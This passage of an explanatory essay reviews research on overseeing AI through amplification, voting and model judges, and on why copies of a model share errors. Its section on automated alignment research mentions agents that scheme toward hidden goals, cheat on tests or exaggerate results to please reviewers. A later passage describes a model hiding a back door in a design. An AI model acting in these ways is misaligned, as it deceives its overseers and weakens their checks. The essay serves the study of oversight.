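In theory, reinforcement learning should tolerate overseer errors better. If an overseer who awards scores between 0 and 1 fails 1 per cent of the time, the average score for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model trained to maximise the score should still avoid an action that the overseer nearly always rates as terrible. This protection holds only to the extent that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour, and any remaining error rate can compound in the next round.

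### Reliability amplification

Christiano had proposed a more deliberate remedy in 2016, called reliability amplification. He assumed that an agent has a small probability ε of behaving badly and might then actively work against the others. Three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

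- If all three agents are good, the chosen action is good.
- If two or three are bad, the system probably fails. This has a probability of about 3ε², which is 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent.
- If exactly one is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε, everything depends on whether the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as better.

If the bad proposal wins in a fraction f of the mixed cases, voting multiplies the failure rate by about 3f, because mixed cases occur with probability about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would make f one third and leave the failure rate at about ε, so the discussion would have gained nothing. In the best case, the good agents always prevail, only the failures with two or more bad agents remain, and the error rate falls from ε to the order of ε².

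In the 243-leaf tree, each level of splitting multiplies a small failure rate by about three, because each answer depends on three subanswers. Voting at every level multiplies the rate by about 3f, where f is the fraction of cases with two good agents and one bad one in which the bad agent wins. To stop errors from growing, 3f × 3 must be less than 1, so the good agents must win more than eight of every nine such cases. They must win somewhat more often once cases with two bad agents are counted.

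Even in the best case, where distillation copies each system perfectly, voting reduces errors over successive rounds only if the starting error rate is low enough. If each round splits questions into three and three independent versions of the resulting system vote, the threshold is about 4.4 per cent. Five rounds reduce a starting error rate of 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but raise one of 5 per cent to 34 per cent. Real distillation adds errors of its own, so the starting model must be more accurate still. Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure both limit how far ε can fall.

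Voting also has a cost in capability. Agents who spend part of their time discussing and criticising proposals have less time to think about the problem. Christiano therefore asked when the two kinds of amplification, used in alternation, make progress on both counts. Four quantities matter:

- Δ′ is the capability gained in one round of ordinary amplification.
- R′ is the factor by which that round makes failures more frequent.
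- Δ is the capability lost in one round of reliability amplification.
- R is the factor by which that round makes failures rarer.

Suppose the developers run a rounds of ordinary amplification and b rounds of reliability amplification. Failures become no more frequent overall if R^b is at least as large as R′^a, which means that b must be at least a × log R′ / log R. Capability rises overall if aΔ′ is greater than bΔ. Putting the smallest permissible b into the second condition gives

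Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability the system gains per unit of reliability it loses, and the right side is the capability it loses per unit of reliability it regains. If each round of splitting makes failures three times as frequent and each round of voting makes them a tenth as frequent, one round of voting offsets the added failures from about two rounds of splitting. The scheme then makes progress as long as a round of voting reduces capability by less than about two rounds of splitting increase it.

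If voting cuts ε to the order of ε², the condition becomes easier to meet as ε shrinks, because R grows. If voting only multiplies ε by a constant, the developers have to measure the four quantities, with no guarantee that the condition holds. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some procedure would meet the condition, but he was far from certain. He also assumed that the voters have roughly equal abilities, so the scheme breaks if one hostile voter is much smarter than the others.

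Another problem, raised by a reader of the proposal, is that the argument needs ε to be small on every question, but a real model may fail nearly always on a few questions and almost never on the rest. Voting makes the results worse on those few. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make them harder to find.

### When many answers are acceptable

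Engineers have long built reliable computers from unreliable parts by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. This works because a calculation has one correct result, so any two machines that work properly will give the same answer.

Most questions an overseer cares about have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent picks among them at random. If three copies of the agent each pick an answer, the chance that any two match is only about 3 per cent. A match also gives the overseer no further evidence that the answer is good, since two copies are as likely to agree on the bad answer as on any particular good one. The error rate therefore stays at 1 per cent however many copies vote, unless they can evaluate each other's answers, which is harder than counting identical ones and which they may do badly.

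Tasks with several steps are harder still. Suppose three agents are planning a transit system. One has trams in mind, another bus lanes and the third an extension of the existing railway. All three plans are sensible, and the agents vote for the first step of the tram plan. Only one agent knows the rest of that plan, so the other two cannot easily correct a mistake it makes at the next step, and the project in effect depends on that agent alone. To keep the protection of three agents, they would have to agree on a shared plan in enough detail for any of them to continue it. It would also be enough if every pair of agents could agree on such a plan, with the third able to arbitrate between them.

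### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports the clearest success for voting. A language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

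Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that moves a different disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the next call. No call received any other part of the history.

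For each move, the system went on collecting answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k),

and a task of s moves succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. For a target success rate t, the lead needed is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε),

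rounded up. The number of moves appears only inside a logarithm, so a task with a trillion moves needs a lead only about twice as large as one with a million. If one call costs c, the expected cost of the whole task is about c × s × k / (1 − 2ε). For the 20-disk puzzle and a 95 per cent chance of a perfect solution, the formulas give these values:

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per move |
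|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors in a million moves, on average. The last row shows how quickly the number of votes needed rises as the error rate ε approaches one half, where voting stops working.

The total cost also rises steeply with the number of moves each call has to produce, because two answers match only if they agree on every move. At an error rate of 1 per cent per move, giving each call 100 moves roughly doubles the total cost, and giving each call 1,000 moves multiplies it by about 17,000. Voting on whole trees fails in the 243-leaf example for the same reason.

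The system also discarded suspect answers before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to ramble and to break the required format. About 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. In the final run, the system discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again. If a share v of the answers survives, this divides the cost formula by v, which raises the cost only slightly when v is close to 1.

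Discarding long answers did little for the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves in the entire run, but there were many more with a lenient program that repaired badly formatted answers. Errors clustered on particular moves, and some came with visible signs of confusion that the system could use to reject them.

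The final run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Based on error rates from a sample of moves, an open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost for the whole task. GPT-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model, was chosen instead because OpenAI's service was more reliable. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even with no errors. With k set to 3, the run produced every move correctly. Three rounds of voting settled the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially. One move needed 18 rounds. In sample wrong answers for that move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. It is unclear why this position caused so much more trouble than similar ones, and a slightly stronger tendency to misread it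 would have ended the run.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the decomposition, so no component had to work out what to do next. Every move has exactly one right answer under the fixed strategy, so a program can count votes by exact match. The positions of the 20 disks are all the state a call needs. The correct moves are known in advance, so the researchers could measure ε cheaply before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly, and say they chose it to study how reliably models carry out instructions.

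They also made a first attempt at letting models choose the decomposition. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and others vote on the proposals. The partial answers are combined in the same way. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, the system reached a perfect score as the number of votes increased, and on six-digit numbers it reached 95 per cent. Arithmetic problems have a single right answer, so this tests how well models find a decomposition but not what happens when good answers differ.

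Additional attempts have helped less on more open tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. One study tested ten agents on general tasks and found that sampling several attempts did not reliably improve results, because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded. On a travel-planning test whose constraints a program can check, strong reasoning models on their own produced valid plans about 10 per cent of the time, while the best combination of a model and external checkers reached about 65 per cent. Those planning results date from 2024, and today's models would do better on their own, but they illustrate how much a dependable check can add.

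### Whether errors lead to more errors

So far we have assumed ε is constant. In a long run by a single model, ε may rise or fall, and which it does affects whether an overseer should split up the run at all.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors accumulate on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn it gets one of the words and has to add the matching number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with constant probability p and never corrects its errors, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A small reduction in the error rate per step therefore lets the model complete much longer tasks.

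But accuracy on individual steps fell as the run went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of having made no errors dropped below half within 15 turns. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's record of its earlier answers and varied how many of them were wrong. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy had fallen somewhat by the hundredth turn, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, perhaps because models learn in training to continue a text the way it began.

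Larger models handled longer tasks much better but remained just as open to this second effect. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The 2025 reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures on three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of them resembled the second effect, though they warn that deciding whether a step is correct in those tests is a matter of judgement.

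Two of the attempted fixes bear on amplification. Showing the model only its most recent turns kept it accurate for longer, and an overseer does roughly the same thing by giving each subquestion to a fresh copy. Majority voting at each turn barely helped. This is compatible with the million-step Hanoi result, because the voters here all read the same flawed record and answered without reasoning, while each voter in the Hanoi run saw one position and worked through it. Fresh copies avoid errors in the history of the work, but they are still exposed to mistakes in the subanswers they receive.

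Evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI models, times people on software and research tasks and records how often models succeed at tasks of each length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the task.

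If the risk of failure stayed constant during a task, splitting the task would make no difference, because ten six-minute pieces would together be as risky as one hour. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra number for how risk changes over time. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means that risk declines. His estimates for AI agents were all below 1, mostly near 0.6. Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis of constant risk because of these estimates, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

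If an agent's risk of failure declines during a run, splitting the work is harmful because, as *On economics of ASI agents* points out, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate. Suppose one agent completes a task half the time, and the task is instead divided equally among ten fresh agents who must all succeed. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, they all succeed about 18 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote of three agents on each piece raises this to 49 per cent, which is about the single agent's success rate for three times the compute. With a shape parameter of 1.5, which means that risk rises during a run, splitting alone raises success from 50 to 80 per cent.

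METR's curve cannot show which of these explanations is true. Suppose an agent has a constant 5 per cent risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 50 per cent risk per hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 72.5 per cent on one-hour tasks and 40 per cent on five-hour tasks. Someone who assumed that all the tasks were equally hard would expect 20 per cent at five hours, and would wrongly conclude that the risk declines during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks help to separate the two explanations, and Zhao cites an analysis of such runs that found rising risk in METR's data. Even this method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour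 task.

The data have other weaknesses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions that there are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the results are sensitive to the choice of curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the results about as well without assuming a chain of subtasks, any of which an agent might fail. It instead treats the length of a task like the rating of a chess opponent.

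Zhao's own experiments avoid these difficulties by giving a model the same problem at two lengths and comparing its accuracy on the steps that both versions share. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared first steps every time. The largest single cause appeared to be the longer lists in the prompt, although on one of the models they explained only about half of the lost accuracy.

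This favours small calls that contain only the material they need. It agrees with the Hanoi results, in which the error rate per move barely changed as the puzzle grew from a few disks to twenty. An overseer can get the same benefit only if somebody knows which material each step needs. A move in the puzzle needs the positions of the disks, but a change to a large program may depend on a decision that another agent made hundreds of steps earlier.

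## Errors that every copy of a model shares

When each copy got 1 per cent of questions wrong, three independent votes per leaf made the 243-leaf tree right about 93 per cent of the time. If half of those errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong, those questions make up 0.5 per cent of the total. If they are scattered at random among the leaves, the tree avoids all of them with probability 0.995^243, or about 30 per cent, so the root can't be right more often than that, however many copies vote.

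For a ceiling of 90 per cent, the share of questions that every copy gets wrong would have to be about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,300. In practice, shared failures probably cluster by subject, so trees about a weak subject would nearly always fail, while many other trees would contain no shared failures.

Extra votes do harm on a question that most copies get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time and there are two possible answers, a majority of 11 is wrong about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With more possible answers, the outcome depends on which answer is most common. A right answer given by 30 per cent of copies will win if the wrong answers get 10 per cent each, but lose if a single wrong answer gets 40 per cent. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves the general result and describes voting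 as a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Compared with using a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Agreement among the answers was not a reliable guide to which questions voting would help on. Where Llama's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6 per cent of the time. Far fewer of these questions would be too hard for today's models, but voting can still lower accuracy on any questions that are too hard for them.

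### Where the copies get the same mistakes

The copies in an amplified system have the same weights and learned from the same data. Suppose the project reports in that data typically understate construction costs, so that every copy does too. If a transit design has 100 parts of similar cost, and each estimate is off by 5 per cent in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about half a per cent, but if every estimate is 5 per cent too low, the total is also 5 per cent too low.

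Shared errors can also come from H, the person whose judgements the model imitates. For example, H might consistently give too little weight to maintenance. The earlier experiments with an unreliable overseer suggest that a model tends to drop random mistakes and learn the ones that follow a pattern. If so, distillation would mainly remove errors that voting could have removed anyway. Adding more overseers helps only if they don't share H's bias.

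A flaw can also grow from round to round. Once X has learned it, every copy of X repeats it in the next amplification step, and H uses their answers to produce the next training examples. If each round lowers cost estimates by 2 per cent, they are about 18 per cent too low after ten rounds. Someone who compared each new model only with its predecessor would see a small difference every time.

Training does little to correct such a flaw, because it compares X with a team made of copies of X. If both are wrong in the same way, their answers match, and the match counts as success. H can ask a copy whether the cost estimates look too low, but the copy will judge them by the same mistaken idea of what things cost. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an online critique of the method, makes this point about the copies that summarise information and predict outcomes for H. A shared bias is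 enough for them to steer H's decisions without colluding, and by the time H suspects a problem, "the tools themselves are corrupted".

Someone working with Ought replied that amplification divides work into tasks people can understand, so people could inspect the tree of tasks and trace a problem to specific questions. That helps if somebody already suspects a certain kind of question and the tree still exists. After distillation, the model answers without the tree.

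A program can catch some errors without knowing any answers, by looking for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give an example in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where models are asked separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers contain no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled answers can distinguish this case from one in which both models accept only the true claim. On three sets of text questions, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the set, but the contradiction check could guarantee only that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false.

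Every copy in these examples answers honestly. Shared weaknesses exist even without an adversary, though an adversary could make things worse by searching for inputs that trigger them.

### How similar the mistakes of different models are

An overseer could try to avoid shared errors by using models from several developers. How much this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right:

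similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Similarity is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on about 81 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is 0.46.

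Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

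The same study found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more accurate, even when it compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Models used as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. An overseer who trained a strong model on these verdicts would teach it the judge's mistakes.

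Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong, and neither establishes why more accurate models resemble each other.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what a whole panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of voting on legal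 questions.

| Questions | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence inference, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

On the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, and a vote gave no way to tell which group was right. An overseer might not know which single model was best either, so the table somewhat overstates the accuracy lost by voting.

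Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can miss the worst failures, which all the models share. Suppose three models face four equally common kinds of question. All three fail on the first kind, and a different one of them fails on each of the others. Each model then fails on half the questions, and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three also fail together on a quarter of questions, rather than the eighth expected from independent failures.

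Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. No vote among these models could have got those problems right. Amplification can sometimes do better, because splitting a question may lead to an answer that no single copy would have given directly. But at the leaves, where questions are not split any further, voting still cannot correct an error that every copy makes.

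### Sincere agents and a misleading safety assessment

Shared errors matter most where wrong answers are hard to detect. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research. In the paper's model of this plan, each generation of agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers following this process could approve a dangerous system even if none of the research agents is scheming.

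Developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge what that evidence implies. If human judgement is systematically wrong about this, agents that learn from it will repeat the mistakes, and human reviewers are unlikely to catch them. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

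The assessment can fail even if every study is sound. Suppose researchers start with a 20 per cent probability that the new system is scheming, and ten studies each divide the odds of scheming by three. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to less than one in 200,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then at least one in 50. The dependence may be hard to see, because a group of studies can fail together even if no two of them appear related, as with the three models above.

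In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such a mistake. Here the first clear evidence might be the behaviour of the deployed system.

In amplification, H therefore has to know how the ten subanswers depend on each other, even if each one is good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities. H could ask about this dependence in another subquestion, but copies that all take the theory for granted may not recognise it as an assumption. Experts would also still find some subquestions hard to judge, such as how much can be inferred about a stronger model from an experiment on a weaker one.

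The paper argues that assessments could go wrong but does not measure how often they would. Its definition of a non-scheming agent also covers insincere agents, such as those that cheat on a test or exaggerate their results to please a reviewer. Optimisation pressure causes those failures, but it does not cause the failure to combine evidence correctly, since ten entirely sincere researchers can rely on the same false theory.

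### Different models, human checks and tests with known answers

The evidence for using different models is stronger than the voting results suggest. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its default response. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did this. That is far below the 60 per cent agreement on the multiple-choice leaderboard, partly because these questions were open-ended and partly because the second model had to repeat the error every time. Adding information from a second model's internal activity also made such errors easier to detect.

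But less correlated errors don't necessarily mean many fewer shared ones. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two checkers that each accept 10 per cent of false claims would both accept 1 per cent if their errors were independent. They would both accept 4.2 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3 per cent if it were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families respectively, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the actual rate of joint acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and didn't lower it at all with a second type of classifier. Disagreement between two checkers exposed about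 40 per cent of the more accurate one's errors. So a second model is useful as a source of warnings, but its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

A model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared groups of three human raters with models on 3,957 safety-related items. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 per cent to 78 per cent. However, the 260 ways of choosing that the researchers tried did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

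The advantage also shrank when the model helped. Unaided raters were right on 36.7 per cent of the items Sonnet got wrong, but raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6 per cent. In another method, which resembled task decomposition, Gemini split each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The share of its errors that people corrected fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, even though their overall accuracy rose by two points. In 86.5 per cent of sessions on one dataset, the person had no subtasks to answer from scratch. The study's design can't prove that the assistance caused these drops, but they are what one would expect if people adopt the model's mistakes.

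*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same tendency in people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and became more confident even in wrong answers. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people on questions the model had got wrong, but did not help overall. The paper also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

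A person who answers before seeing the model's answer is therefore a more independent check. This is practical for a single leaf question or a sample of leaf questions, but it doesn't work for the whole transit plan, because the person needed help with that.

Tests with known answers avoid the problem of agreement because they check the system's answers against a source outside the system, but they require many questions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that every copy gets fewer than 0.5 per cent of questions wrong together, a system has to answer about 600 test questions without a failure. It has to answer about 7,000 to show that the rate is below the 0.04 per cent required for the 243-leaf tree. The answer key must also be reliable, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why models from different companies give the same confident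 wrong answer.

The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out shared errors from claims that two models had accepted. Given one shared error and one true claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar datasets but only about 65 per cent of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest making tests more realistic by giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff.

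### Rarer errors that are harder to notice

As models become more capable, shared errors seem to become both rarer and harder to notice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence. It compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight attempts were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But the wrong answers were more often identical, on all five sets of problems and for both models. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30 to 49 per cent. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of errors they repeated in every sample stayed level or rose slightly. An overseer who uses disagreement as a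 warning will therefore get fewer warnings from more capable models, and only part of that drop will reflect better answers.

Whether the overseer still benefits from better models depends on how many questions the tree contains. If better models cut the share of questions that every copy gets wrong by the same factor of 2.7 that Althoubi found for difficult problems, from 0.5 to about 0.18 per cent, the ceiling for the 243-leaf tree would rise from 30 to 64 per cent. Splitting the questions once more, into 729 leaves, would lower it to 26 per cent.

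## Knowledge that cannot be set out in steps a person can check

The voting calculations assumed that somebody could recognise a right answer to each leaf question. But a model can be right for reasons nobody can write down, and then the overseer has no way to confirm the answer.

Suppose a child weighs 18 kilograms and needs a medicine whose leaflet specifies 15 milligrams per kilogram. The doctor prescribes 270 milligrams. A helper with no medical training can check this dose by weighing the child, reading the leaflet and multiplying, because the doctor reasoned in explicit steps that the helper can repeat.

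Suppose a dermatologist looks at a mole and says it should come off. When asked why, she mentions an uneven border and two shades of brown, but last month she left alone plenty of moles that had both. Her verdict depends on how this mole compares with the tens of thousands she has examined, many of which a laboratory later tested. An overseer could ask helpers whether the border is uneven, how many colours there are and whether the mole has grown, but combining their answers gives the verdict of a checklist. If the dermatologist is right more often than the checklist, it is because she has learned from practice to weigh features in a way she can't state.

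The overseer can still look up the expert's record. If the laboratory has confirmed nine in ten of her recent verdicts on moles, that is a short argument for believing the next one, and the overseer can check it without knowing anything about moles. This works because the laboratory settles each case within days and the next mole will probably resemble earlier ones. No laboratory can report which of two transit designs was better for a city, so the overseer can't check a transit planner's record in the same way.

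Neural networks acquire most of their knowledge the way the dermatologist does, by adjusting to examples. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, an online essay, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' movements many days ahead. Something in its weights fills the role that the law of gravitation fills for us. But asking copies of the network about gravity would not reveal this knowledge, because nobody trained them to put it into words.

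A model trained end to end (directly on questions and outcomes) can therefore make better-informed predictions than a person helped by copies of a model. Suppose such a model has learned from the records of a thousand cities and predicts that the cheaper transit design will lose its passengers within five years. H's tree of helpers finds no reason to expect this. H can either ignore the prediction, in which case the city doesn't benefit from what the model has learned, or accept it without being able to check it, and so stop overseeing the model.

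### The universality condition

In 2019 Christiano tried to state what an overseer would need to avoid this position. He called the property ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has it if the overseer is better informed than any computation that is not too large, which might be a trained network or the whole process that trained it.

An observer can easily find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so the observer has to attribute beliefs to it. For example, if a program prints 1 for the number 113 and would have printed 0 if 113 were not prime, an observer can say that it "knows" 113 is prime. An observer can also infer from a chess program's moves which side it expects to win. Christiano wanted A's beliefs to be at least as good as those that any reasonable method of this kind would attribute to C.

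He couldn't simply require A to be more accurate about everything, because even true evidence sometimes misleads. Learning that a patient has never smoked rightly lowers the estimated risk of lung cancer, and this makes the estimate worse for a non-smoker who has the disease. So he defined "better informed" from the standpoint of a third party who has to decide whom to trust. Write E for that person's expectations, E_A for A's and E_C for those attributed to C. Then E_A *dominates* E_C, as judged by E, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

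E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

Suppose the third party learns that A expects a tunnel to cost $2 billion and that C's beliefs imply $3 billion. Under this condition the third party should expect about $2 billion. If C's figure would still change the third party's estimate, C has some information that A lacks.

No fixed overseer can do this for computations of every size, so Christiano allowed A to grow with C and wrote it A[C]. The family of overseers is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hoped A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C, since an overseer that required a thousand times as much compute as the model would be of little use.

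If the condition holds, C should have no expected advantage in tricking A. In one of his examples, C proposes a design for a computer with a hidden back door. If C's design is any evidence that the back door will work, A must already have taken that into account. C could still succeed by luck if it acts on an assumption that A had good reason to think silly.

One reader objected that outputs alone can't determine what a system believes, because the observer first has to assume something about how the system goes wrong. Christiano acknowledged that "reasonable" attribution was the least formal part of the definition. Decomposition creates another difficulty. Christiano imagined restricting H to small inputs because he did not expect a person to behave sensibly when given arbitrarily complicated material. But people can use some of their know-how only on large inputs. If each helper sees one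 square millimetre of the photograph, nobody sees the mole, and the tree loses both the dermatologist's judgement and the model's.

### Which computations are hard to match

Christiano thought some learned methods would give an amplified overseer little trouble. Suppose training finds a program that predicts by deducing from a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can look at the training data, work out that the axioms make the observed results likely, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. It can then follow the same deductions.

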